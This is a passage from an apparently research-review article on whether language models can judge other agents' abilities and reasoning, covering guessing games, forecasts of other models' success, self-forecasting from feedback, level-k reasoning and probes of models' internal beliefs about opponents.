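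The two-player version gives more reason to doubt that the guesses came from careful reasoning about the opponent. With two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 can't lose and there is no need to predict the opponent. Against a first-year economics student, the models still guessed between 19 and 26 on average, and none of them mentioned in their explanations that 0 can't lose. They seem to have applied the usual two or three steps down from 50 anyway.

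Teo argues that models retrieve a level that suits the type of game and keep it, instead of working one out from the situation. As evidence, Teo cites Qwen 2.5 models, which kept their contributions steady or raised them over repeated rounds of a money-sharing game, while people's contributions fell. Older models may not have taken any steps of reasoning. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50 in a three-player guessing game. The 72 students in that experiment expected the models to choose lower numbers, and guessed 23 on average against them, compared with 29 against other people.

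The guesses in Alekseenko and colleagues' experiment are also hard to treat as projection because the researchers told each model in the prompt that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model that assumed its opponents were its equals was following instructions. A better experiment would leave out that statement and ask each model to forecast the others' average as well as make a guess. A model that guessed 3 would be overrating its opponents if it had forecast an average of 4, but if it had forecast 37, it would be reciting the equilibrium.

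### How people judge others

People also tend to assume others know what they know, the psychologist Raymond Nickerson argues in *The Projective Way of Knowing*. He calls this heuristic generally useful but says it goes wrong because people often apply it uncritically. As one result, teachers systematically overpredict what their students know, according to Tullis and Feder (2022). In the four experiments of *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, they had people study trivia questions and estimate, over several rounds, how many novices would know each answer. This design changes the predictor's knowledge while the novices stay the same, which the study of exam questions did not do.

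However, projection isn't automatic. *Predicting others' knowledge* reports three further experiments testing whether people always start from their own knowledge. The results suggest that people weigh the available cues, giving more weight to the more informative ones. If models do something similar, a description of the partner might reduce projection even before any feedback.

The closest human counterpart to estimating a partner's ability is an experiment in *Self-Other Mergence in the Frontal Cortex during Cooperation and Competition* (Wittmann, Kolling and colleagues, 2016). Twenty-four people played short reaction-time games and, after each one, saw separate scores for themselves and two other players. Before each game, they rated how well they and one of the others would do. In some rounds they also decided whether to cooperate with that player, which added their scores together.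 In other rounds they decided whether to compete, in which case only the difference between their scores counted.

The researchers fixed all the scores in advance so that a person's own scores varied independently of the other players' scores. Shared difficulty therefore couldn't produce a link between a person's own scores and their ratings of someone else. People's ratings of another player mostly followed that player's scores, but the raters' own scores also influenced them, even though the raters had just seen explicit feedback about both players.

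People who perform well overestimate those they cooperate with and underestimate competitors, according to *Causal manipulation of self-other mergence in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex* (Wittmann, Trudel and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up using brain stimulation. Simply projecting their own performance onto others would raise both estimates. An experiment that tested language models only with partners, or only with opponents, could miss this difference.

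## Do language models' forecasts of other models improve when they are told the results?

A model that at first overestimates its partners might correct its forecasts once it sees their results. The most direct test is Todasco's experiment from December 2025, which used GPT-5 to generate 100 mathematics and logic questions, such as whether a large number is prime, and gave them to six target models. DeepSeek R1 answered 97 correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R2 answered 95 each, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 90. Claude 3 Haiku answered only 38 correctly, and Gemma 2 2B only 22.

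Three other models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) then forecast whether each target would answer each question correctly. They saw the question and a short description of each target's size and supposed strengths, but not its name. After every round of 25 questions, they were told which targets had answered which questions correctly. In the plain condition, they only answered yes or no. In the betting condition, they also staked fictional coins on each forecast and tried to finish with as many coins as possible. Each predictor completed three runs per condition, so each condition had nine runs and 5,400 forecasts.

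### Learning which targets are weak

Accuracy rose in both conditions, and rose more with bets.

| Round | Plain forecasts | Forecasts with bets | Same answer for every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 75.3% | 87.3% |
| 2 | 74.7% | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 84.4% | 88.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| All | 79.1% | 81.5% | 86.2% |

The last column shows how a predictor would score if it ignored the questions and always guessed each target's more common result, which is yes for the four strong models and no for the two weak ones. Out of 100 questions, this rule is right 97, 95, 95, 90, 78 and 62 times, an average of 86.2%. Todasco's paper does not include this column, but it follows from the published results.

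The rule's scores by round come from one of Mistral's betting runs. In that run, Mistral predicted failure on every question for Gemma and Haiku and success on everything else, except in 25 forecasts about Gemini. Its scores suggest that those 25 forecasts were its whole first round. If so, its accuracy in the other three rounds is the rule's accuracy, and the rule's first-round accuracy can be calculated from the rule's total.

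The fixed rule also did worse in the second round, so the plain forecasts may have got worse there because the round was harder. The plain forecasts ended 2.9 percentage points above where they started, but the fixed rule, which does not learn from results, gained 2.0 points, so the plain forecasts hardly improved relative to it. The forecasts with bets did improve relative to the rule. They started 12 points below it, came within 1 point after one set of results, and were 2 to 4 points below it after that.

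A predictor beat the rule in only one of the 72 rounds across the 18 runs, by two forecasts out of 150. In three of the betting runs, the predictor matched the rule's score exactly in each of the last three rounds, so those predictors had probably stopped distinguishing between questions. The final accuracy is therefore consistent with predictors learning base rates, but it doesn't show that any of them learned which questions a target would fail.

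Todasco's reading of the logs also fits this. Early in a run, the predictors were fairly optimistic about the weak models, even on large primes and high powers. After seeing several failures, they predicted failure more readily. Over all four rounds, the predictors forecast that Gemma and Haiku would each succeed on 48% of questions when they made plain forecasts, and on 29% and 32% when they also placed bets. The true figures were 22% and 38%. In 11 of the 18 runs, the predictor forecast the same number of successes for both, so it seems to have learned that both models were weak but not that Gemma was a good deal weaker than Haiku.

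The early optimism may have come from the descriptions of the models, which were flattering. Gemma's, for example, included the phrase "solid performance for lightweight tasks". The predictors were strong models themselves, so they may also have projected their own abilities onto the others, but Todasco doesn't report how many of the questions they could answer.

A misleading description could also cause an underestimate, and results didn't always correct it. Todasco described DeepSeek R1 as a mid-sized model good at general language understanding and code completion, and didn't mention mathematics. In one of its plain runs, Mistral predicted that R1 would succeed on only 37 of 100 questions. Even if Mistral predicted failure on all 25 first-round questions, it must have predicted at least 38 more failures in the next three rounds, after learning that R1 had answered at least 22 of the first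 25 correctly.

### What yes-or-no forecasts can hide

A predictor could have learned something about the questions without becoming more accurate. Gemma correctly answered 16 of the 34 yes-or-no questions, about what guessing would achieve, and 6 of the 66 numerical ones. A predictor that had learned these rates should give Gemma a 47% probability of success on each yes-or-no question and 9% on each numerical one. Those forecasts would have an AUROC of about 0.75, well above chance. But both probabilities are below 50%, so if the predictor had to choose between right and wrong, it would predict that Gemma would get every question wrong. It would be 78% accurate, the same as a predictor that had learned only Gemma's overall success rate.

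The bets could in principle have revealed such knowledge, because a predictor could stake more on the forecasts it was surer of. Larger stakes did go with more accurate forecasts:

| Coins staked | Number of bets | Forecasts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 99% |

Todasco considers this the main finding, since a bare yes or no doesn't show how confident a predictor is. However, it isn't good evidence of knowledge about particular questions. A predictor would produce much the same table by betting heavily on the four strong models and lightly on the two weak ones. Timing could also contribute, because predictors could bet more in later rounds, when their forecasts were better anyway. Each predictor began with a million coins for 150 bets, so its average first-round stake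 couldn't exceed about 6,700. By the start of the last round, the average bankroll was 4.3 million.

Only 2 of the 170 largest bets were wrong, whereas betting that the strong models would succeed on randomly chosen questions would have produced about 10 errors. The predictors therefore probably did identify some questions as especially safe. They could have done so just by reading the questions, since solving 10*x* + 28 = 128 is clearly easier than checking whether 67,273,901 is prime. To tell whether the results taught them anything more, we would need to check whether their stakes distinguished a given target's passes from its failures better in later rounds.

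### Did the results cause the improvement?

Todasco presents the experiment as a pilot, and it is small, with nine runs per condition from only three predictors. The overall difference between the conditions, 81.5% against 79.1%, was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). The betting runs improved more between the first and last rounds, and this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.011), but almost half of it came from their lower start. They were 4.1 points behind in the first round, before any results were given, and 4.9 points ahead in the last.

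The prompt in the betting condition addressed the predictors as expert gamblers, gave them a different goal, and included a running balance along with the results. Any of these changes could have made the predictors attend more closely to their errors, or pushed them towards safe, uniform forecasts.

A more basic problem is that every run included feedback. A group that answered the same four rounds without seeing results would have shown how much forecasts change with practice alone. Feedback is the most likely cause of the change in the betting runs, because the sudden jump towards the fixed rule came after the first round, but this is an inference from the timing. Predictors also saw every target's results, not just those of partners they had chosen, which is more help than they would often get in practice.

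### Learning from one's own failures

The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, also from December 2025, controls difficulty better, although the models were forecasting their own success. The researchers collected 271 Python tasks that every tested model solved and 193 that every model failed, and adjusted the tasks slightly for GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. They then wrote out all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine contracts and filled each order with randomly chosen tasks. Across these orders, half the tasks at every position are solvable, so a change between the first contract and the ninth can't come from easier tasks.

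The design also makes the experiment more like forecasting other models than it first appears. The models all passed and failed the same tasks, so a forecaster could have predicted every result just by knowing what is hard for language models in general.

Barkan and colleagues measured four things that "learning from feedback" could mean, and two of the models show how far apart they can be.

| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4.1 |
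|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | Fell somewhat, stayed too high | Hardly changed |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | Did not improve | Improved slightly |
| Share of contracts accepted | Fell to about half by the fifth | Hardly changed |
| Profit per contract | Rose | Stayed near zero |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting any better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. To see how, suppose a model accepts a share *a* of the solvable contracts and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones. Half the contracts are solvable, and each accepted contract gains or loses a dollar, so the average profit per contract offered is (*a* − *b*)/2 dollars. A model that accepts everything earns nothing on average. If it accepts 98% of the solvable contracts and 90% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 4 cents. If it is stricter and accepts 65% and 35%, it earns 15 cents. Both pairs of rates are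 possible at the same AUROC, about 0.7. The stricter model turns down many contracts it could have fulfilled, but even more that it would have failed.

Being stricter raised earnings only because the model could already tell good contracts from bad ones a little. If it had turned down contracts at random, *a* and *b* would have fallen together and it would still have earned nothing.

A small fall in stated confidence was enough to make Claude Sonnet 3.5 much more selective about contracts because it was risk-averse. A model that cared only about average profit would accept any contract it thought it had more than a 50% chance of completing. Barkan and colleagues used each model's choices to estimate the stated probability at which it switched from declining to accepting, and found that every model's threshold was above 50%. For example, a model with a threshold of 75% that gives itself about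 an 80% chance on most tasks will accept nearly all contracts. If a few failures lower its forecasts to 70%, it will decline most of them, even if it still overestimates its chances by 20 points.

GPT-4.1 shows the reverse. Its discrimination improved slightly, but it went on accepting nearly all the contracts, so the improvement earned it almost nothing.

Most of the other models fell between these two. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts, and their AUROC rose only slightly. Several smaller models became worse at discriminating. More capable models didn't always learn better, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

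Some of the caution may come from the instructions, where each model read that accepting a contract and then failing "indicates that you were overconfident" and that it should be more judicious in future. A model that declined more contracts after a failure was partly following instructions, though GPT-4.1 received the same advice and barely changed. Models also saw results only for contracts they accepted, so the more cautious ones had fewer results to learn from. The researchers switched off extended reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before forecasting, so the results may understate what such models can do when they can reason at length about their past results.

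In both experiments, feedback changed how often models expected success, or how often they acted on that expectation, far more than it improved their ability to tell which tasks would succeed. The amount of evidence may be part of the reason. Todasco's predictors saw 75 results for each target before the last round, and the models in the contract experiment saw at most eight of their own results.

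### Longer records and newer models

Longer records can improve discrimination, at least when a model is judging itself. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their system, XConf, stores a model's past tasks with its stated confidence, the graded result, and a lesson the model writes after seeing the grade. When the model finishes a new task, XConf finds the 50 most similar past tasks on which the model stated similar confidence. It calculates the model's success rate on those tasks, then shows the model the records and prompts it to name any recurring failure and state its confidence again. The final estimate is the average of this success rate and the new confidence.

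On AppWorld, a set of interactive agent tasks where a failed attempt often shows no obvious error, the four models' average AUROC was 0.72 for their ordinary stated confidence and 0.86 with XConf. Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC on AppWorld rose from 0.63 with a record of 100 past tasks to 0.81 with the full record.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether XConf learned from the record only which tasks are hard for all models. They compared successes with failures only among tasks solved by the same number of the other three models. XConf's AUROC was still 0.79, about 0.05 above that of ordinary stated confidence. Replacing a model's record with a different model's record on the same tasks lowered AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six datasets. So most of what XConf learns from a record also applies to other models, presumably because many of the same tasks are hard for different models, and a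 smaller part concerns one model's own weaknesses.

These results show that a list of passes and failures can contain information about individual tasks. They are weaker evidence that a language model can extract this information unaided, because ordinary software finds the relevant cases and does half of the estimating. The model also gives its confidence after doing the task, whereas a delegator would need a forecast before handing the task over. Models can also be trained on outcomes. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, this training taught an agent to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail.

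### Related evidence about other agents

No later experiment seems to have repeated Todasco's design, in which models forecast other models' success on each question and then see the results. Several other studies, some of them earlier than Todasco's, come close, but each lacks part of that design.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) showed a predictor model a general-knowledge question, a target model's answer, and the target's graded answers to the five most similar questions in its record. For Qwen3-32B, adding the graded examples raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.86 when the target was Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.73 to 0.80 when it was Gemma 3 27B. The average calibration error of its stated probabilities fell from about 16 percentage points to between 10 and 12. The smaller Qwen3-8B was slightly worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when it had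 the examples. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that a model needs a certain level of ability to use them.

Qwen3-32B was grading an answer it could already see, and the examples may have helped it grade. A graded answer to a similar question gives information about the subject matter as well as the target model. To separate the two, the researchers could have supplied graded answers from a different model and checked whether the gain disappeared.

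*LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had models judge competition mathematics problems in advance but showed them no results. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b forecast its own success with an AUROC of 0.86, so a model can be good at ranking problems before any feedback. Larger Llama and Gemma models had to decide how much help gpt-oss-120b needed, from a single direct attempt up to a long discussion among several copies. They chose a more expensive method than necessary on 63% to 71% of problems. They may have underrated gpt-oss-120b, or their instructions may just have given them no reason to save money.

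The best test of whether models can use a long record to make question-by-question forecasts had them forecast people's performance. In *FoundationalASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) gave four models the histories of 500 school students on a mathematics practice site. Each history listed at least 50 earlier problems, with each problem's full text, the student's answer and whether it was right. The models then predicted whether the student would get the next problem right.

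This test is hard to pass by learning base rates. From each block of ten problems, it includes only the first that the student got right and the first that the student got wrong. Strong and weak students therefore both succeed on roughly half the test problems, so a model gains little from recognizing whether a student is strong or weak.

Without that help, the models did little better than chance. Their accuracy ranged from 52.3% to 56.2%, while always predicting success would have been 51.3% accurate. The best AUROC was 0.56. Histories of 400 problems helped no more than histories of 50. Llama 3.3 70B also strongly overpredicted success, correctly predicting 85% of the successes but only 13% of the failures.

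The task is difficult partly because students learn as they go, and because the site counted a correct answer as a failure if the student had asked for a hint first. The models were gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Qwen3-Next-80B, none of which was a leading model even when the study appeared. However, Abboud (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, found that small specialised models trained on students' past answers predict their next ones more accurately than language models do.

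Berthon and van der Schaar (2025), in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, simulated students who had mastered some kinds of arithmetic and had particular weaknesses, such as failing whenever a 6 was involved. GPT-4o predicted a student's answers with 98% accuracy when it was given a correct description of the student's strengths and weaknesses. Working out that description from the raw record was much harder. Ordinary summaries usually captured which broad skills a student had mastered but often missed the specific misconceptions.

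Todasco's predictors did something similar when they learned only that two targets were weak. A possible remedy is to separate summarising from forecasting. Berthon and van der Schaar had one model summarise each student's record and another forecast from the summary alone. With this setup, language models were about as accurate as specialised methods.

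## Can language models work out how an opponent reasons from its moves?

Each move in a game is evidence of how the opponent chose it, so an observer can learn more from the moves than from a list of wins and losses. One opponent may lose because it ignores the other players, and another because it considers them but doesn't think far enough ahead. An agent that knows which kind it faces can plan for that opponent's likely mistakes.

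### Levels of reasoning

Economists describe this difference with *level-k* models, such as the one for the beauty contest, where levels 0, 1 and 2 guess about 50, 33 and 22. In any game, a level-0 player doesn't think about the other players, and each higher level makes the best reply to the level below. If *a*ₖ is the level-*k* move and BR stands for "best reply to", then

*a*ₖ = BR(*a*ₖ₋₁).

Depth of reasoning is a kind of capability because it limits which opponents a player can beat. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) warn in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* that deeper reasoners can exploit shallower ones. But a player may be able to reason further than its move shows. In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, a game theorist who expects everyone else to guess 33 should guess 22, however many more steps of reasoning they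 could take. A shallow move can therefore come from limited ability or from expecting the other players to reason little.

Inferring an opponent's depth of reasoning is also different from predicting its next move. In one of Zhang and Sarkar's games, two players each pick a whole number from 50 to 70 and earn that many points. A player earns 24 extra points for being exactly 2 below the opponent, or 8 for being exactly 1 below. Level 0 picks 70, level 1 picks 68 and level 2 picks 66. An observer who has seen an opponent pick 66 every time can predict another 66 just by counting past picks. To predict what the same opponent will bid in an auction, the observer has to recognise that picking 66 reflects two steps of reasoning, then apply two steps to the auction. That prediction is good only if the opponent reasons equally far in both games.

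In some games, a player's moves can't reveal how deeply it reasons. Suppose two players each claim items from a pool and get nothing if their claims overlap. If a level-0 player claims certain items, a level-1 player should claim all the others, and a level-2 player should claim the same items as the level-0 player.

### Do models keep to one level?

Teo claims that models retrieve a level for each type of game and then keep it. The main evidence comes from a *public goods game*, in which four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and choose how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains but the contributor loses 0.6. People usually start by giving about half their tokens. In the human data Teo used for comparison, contributions then fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Among Qwen 2.5 models, they rose at every size from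 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round.

The models also generally failed to adjust to the last round, when a player can keep everything without causing the others to give less later. Even when the prompt announced the final round, the 32-billion-parameter model gave its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings.

However, flat contributions don't show that the models' beliefs stayed fixed. Each group consisted of copies of one model. If every copy gives about 12 tokens, each sees the others giving about 12 and has nothing to correct. When Teo told the largest model how much the others would give, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from them, much like people who cooperate conditionally. The model could respond to information about others, but it may have learned little new from its groups. Scripted partners who gave less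 each round would make a better test.

The beauty contest in the same study can't show whether models work out how an opponent reasons from its moves, because each model played only once. It does show how an observer can misjudge a player's depth of reasoning. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every setting, which is 100 × (2/3)², or two steps down from 100. An observer who assumed a start at 50 would place that guess between levels 0 and 1, although the model may have taken two steps.

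The models also all came from one family, first released in 2024, and Teo notes that more capable models in another benchmark did stop cooperating in the last round.

### Working out a level from past moves

Zhang and Sarkar's experiment, from August 2026, addresses the question more directly because the opponent's level varied from 0 to 9. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the prompt didn't mention levels, but the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. A formula generated these moves with some randomness, so moves with higher payoffs were more likely.

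Besides the 50-to-70 game, there were three others:

- In the *ring game*, five players pick numbers from 1 to 20 and earn bonuses for being 3 below one neighbour or 7 above the other.
- In the *all-pay auction*, two players bid from 0 to 10 and both pay their bids. The higher bidder wins 12, and each gets 6 if they tie.
- In the *demand game*, two players each demand part of a prize of 20. If the demands fit within 20, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise the lower demand earns 80% of itself and the higher earns nothing.

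The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models when the opponent's past moves were at the least random of three settings. An answer counted as correct if it was the best reply to an opponent who always played exactly at its level. The last column, calculated from the study's payoffs and formula, shows how often a level-1 opponent made its most common move.

| Game | Moves at levels 0 to 4 | Told the level | Shown past moves | Most common move |
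|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70 | 70, 68, 66, 64, 62 | 49–91% | 81–91% | 96% |
| Ring | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18 | 41–87% | 55–66% | 84% |
| All-pay auction | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 54–93% | 10–18% | 67% |
| Demand | 20, 19, 18, 17, 16 | 49–88% | 1–3% | 41% |

When the prompt stated the level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest accuracy in every game because it usually stopped one level short once the target passed level 4, though it calculated each best reply correctly. Above level 4, the prompts also switched from describing the opponent's thinking in words to giving its level as a number, so the wording may have caused the error. The other three models scored 71% or more in every game, including the ring game, where continuing the pattern 20, 17, 14, 11 gives the wrong answer at the next step.

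The low scores with past moves may be due to the scoring rather than a failure to infer depth. The scoring ignores the randomness in the opponent's past moves, which changes the best reply. Against a level-1 opponent in the auction, the answer scored as correct is a bid of 2, which earns 7.4 points on average. A bid of 3 earns 8.1 because it also beats the opponent's occasional bids of 2. In the demand game, the answer scored as correct is 18, which earns 5.9 on average, while a demand of 15 earns 10.5. A model that replied sensibly to the past moves would be one level off in the auction and three levels off in the demand game. In fact, the models came within one level in 78% to 90% of the auctions but in at most 6% of the demand games.

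The same problem affects a result that Zhang and Sarkar present as evidence that models don't act on their beliefs. Facing a level-9 opponent in the 50-to-70 game, the models identified its usual move, 52, almost exactly. Zhang and Sarkar scored 50 as the correct reply, but the models picked 70 in 64 of 80 trials. By the study's formula, this opponent plays 52 only about 76% of the time, so picking 50 earns an average of 50 + 0.76 × 24, or about 68 points. Picking 70 always earns 70, so it was a better choice than the reply scored as correct.

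High scores don't prove that the models inferred their opponents' depth of reasoning either. In the 50-to-70 game, a model can usually find the right answer without inferring depth, by subtracting 2 from the opponent's most common move. The models did adapt their moves to their opponents, which is evidence against the idea that the type of game fixes their level of reasoning. To show that they had inferred depth, the researchers would have to give them a record of an opponent's moves in one game and ask for a move against that opponent in another.

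Each model was more accurate when it wrote that the opponent was thinking about the model's own choice. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that such reasoning helps, but a clear record of the opponent's moves could have led the model both to write this and to answer correctly. The pattern disappears when models are compared with each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made such remarks in 6% of trials and was right about 21% of the time overall, while DeepSeek v4 Pro made them in 66% and was right about 18% of the time.

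### Predicting a partner and adapting to it

The rock, paper, scissors results showed that a model can be good at literal theory of mind (predicting others) but poor at functional theory of mind (adapting to them). Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Adapt to Other Agents In-Context?*, measure the first by the share of moves a model predicts correctly. They measure the second by *regret*, the reward a player misses by not playing the best possible strategy against that partner. Over *T* rounds, the average regret is

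(1/*T*) Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *rₜ*),

where *r*\*ₜ is the reward from the best strategy in round *t* and *rₜ* is the reward the player earned.

To test whether poor prediction caused the poor play, researchers told Llama 3 70B exactly what its partner would do next. In each of three games, the partner repeated one move every round. The games were rock-paper-scissors, the *battle of the sexes*, and the *prisoner's dilemma*. In the battle of the sexes, both players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The table shows average regret per round, where lower is better.

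| Player | Rock, paper, scissors | Battle of the sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.44 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| Told the partner's next move | 0.24 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| Told the move and urged to maximise its reward | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Simple learning program | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Knowing the opponent's next move helped, but the model still did worse than a simple program that began without knowing the payoffs. A reluctance to betray could explain the prisoner's dilemma results, but not the results in rock, paper, scissors, where the model knew the opponent's move and which move would beat it but sometimes chose a different one.

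How researchers ask for a prediction can also change its accuracy. Riemer and colleagues found that Mixtral 8x7B's predictions in rock, paper, scissors were 97% accurate when they read off the probabilities it gave to each possible move. Its accuracy was 34%, about the same as guessing, when it reasoned step by step before answering. A single accuracy figure therefore may not reflect everything the model has learned about its opponent.

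### Reading estimates from inside the network

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used *linear probes* to look for those estimates inside Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. Just before a model chooses its move, its internal activity at a given layer is a long list of numbers, *h*. A probe calculates *Wh* + *b*, a set of weighted sums, and turns the result into a prediction, such as the chance that the opponent will play A. The researchers choose the weights *W* and the constants *b* using games where they know the answer, without changing the language model, then test the probe on new games.

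In the main experiments, a model played a two-action game for up to 30 rounds against an opponent that chose A with a fixed, hidden probability. Other games involved guessing a poker opponent's card or finding the one player who didn't know a secret word. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five tasks. The exception was guessing the secret word, where the researchers had to use a cruder method than a trained probe.

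This comparison favours the probes because, for the two-action games, the researchers trained them on about 2,600 games with known answers, while the models had to answer from their prompts alone. A probe can learn to correct a systematic bias, such as estimates that are always too high. The researchers could make the comparison fairer by using the same games to fit a correction to the models' stated answers.

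A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the model's internal activity can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be doing some of the inference itself. Sobotka and colleagues checked for this second problem by training an equally simple predictor on the payoffs and past moves in the prompt. This predictor did nearly as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's chance of playing A, since counting past moves is enough. It did no better than chance on the game's equilibrium and the opponent's type, while the probe did well, so the network must have done some of the inference.

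A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. The researchers also tried a more flexible probe on opponent types. As the tasks became more complex, its accuracy fell in the same way, which makes the second explanation less likely.

In the version of the task closest to inferring how an opponent reasons, the two types of opponent differed only in their payoffs. The model had to work out how each type would play and compare that with the opponent's past moves. Probe accuracy was below 65%, and near chance for some models. Yet when Llama had to choose a move, it made the best reply to the opponent's true type 94% of the time. It may have responded directly to the past moves and payoffs without identifying the type, so its good play isn't evidence that it understood the opponent's reasoning.

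### How the estimates change over a game

A model that learns from experience should use the whole record of its opponent's moves. In round 15, probes needed little training to recover the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's internal activity, but more to recover the ones in between. Sobotka and colleagues compare this to how people tend to remember the beginning and end of a list. They suggest that an opponent could exploit this pattern by behaving well at the start and end and cheating in the middle. However, they didn't test such an opponent, and a move that is easier to recover doesn't necessarily have more influence on the model's choice.

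They also compared the changes in the models' beliefs with Bayesian updating. Suppose one type plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%, as in one of their prompts. Each A should multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, whether it comes in round 1 or round 15. In Llama, the changes the probe detected were about the right size early on but too small later. In all three models, the correlation between the detected changes and the Bayesian ones fell to less than half its starting value by round 10. Some of the shrinkage may occur because a model already close to 100% certain has little room to move. If not, the models were giving later moves too little weight and would be slow to notice that an opponent had changed.

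The researchers also tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had no access to these models' networks, so they used only the models' stated beliefs. All three models drifted in the same way, but GPT-5 and Claude, which reasoned in writing first, drifted more slowly. They were also more accurate in almost every task.

### From belief to move

In the two-action games, all three open-weight models would have earned more by acting on the beliefs the probes extracted. The best reply to those beliefs beat the model's own play in about 95% of games. That figure counts gains of any size, but the average shortfall was large. Llama earned only 34% of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on the probe's estimate would have recovered 96% of what it missed. The models also failed to make the best use of the beliefs they stated, so this result doesn't depend on the probes.

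Some of Llama's bad play came from a preference for the action labelled A, regardless of the opponent. When A was the best reply, the model often gave it a probability above 90%, but when B was best, B's probability was much lower and varied widely. After the researchers swapped the labels, Llama still preferred the action labelled A.

To test whether the beliefs affected the moves, the researchers shifted the models' internal activity along the direction the probe had identified, to represent an opponent with a different strategy. In the two-action games, this moved the models' choices towards the expected ones in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The activity the probe identified therefore affects decisions, though not strongly. Writing the extracted belief into the prompt changed the models' moves much more, but didn't consistently raise their earnings.

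The gap was smaller in a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026. It would have gained from following its own stated beliefs in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28% of three-action games.

### Predicting an unfamiliar agent's decisions

The opponents in those games followed fixed probabilities, whereas real agents respond to offers and arguments. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studies 91 agents that students built for a competition. The agents bargained over how to split a sum of money or negotiated a price. Each used Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, but their prompts and control programs differed, and the predictor couldn't see them. It saw up to 16 of an agent's earlier games and had to predict whether that agent would accept the current offer.

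One approach was to give Gemini 2.5 Flash a record of the agent's earlier games and ask for a prediction. In price negotiations, its AUROC rose from 0.49 with no earlier games to 0.68 with two and 0.79 with 16. So a language model can learn something about an unfamiliar agent from a short record in its prompt.

A second approach did better. The researchers had a small language model read the current game and used its internal activity instead of its answer. They combined this activity with the offers, other details of the game and a numerical summary of the conversation. A separate statistical model then made the prediction, using the target's earlier games and up to 3,000 decisions by 13 other agents.

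| Method, with 16 earlier games | Bargaining (AUROC) | Negotiation (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash directly | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Statistical model without the internal activity | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical model with it | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The full method gained 6.1 percentage points over direct prompting in bargaining and 6.7 in negotiation. Roughly two thirds of each gain came from adding the small model's internal activity, which was also more useful than its answers. As in Sobotka and colleagues' experiments, the model contained information that its answers didn't fully reflect. But Gemini didn't have the 3,000 decisions by other agents, so the comparison doesn't show how well it could have used them.

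Direct prompting was much worse at predicting the size of the target's next offer. Even with 16 earlier bargaining games, it was typically less accurate than always guessing the average offer. The full method had a typical error of $473 on a $10,000 split, compared with $552 without the internal activity.

Shapira and colleagues predicted decisions, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't necessarily reveal how capable an agent was. In the bargaining game, delay reduced each side's payoff, sometimes at a rate the other side couldn't see. An agent that regularly accepted poor offers might have been a weak negotiator, or a good one that would have lost a lot by waiting.

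## Do language models learn which partner to rely on?

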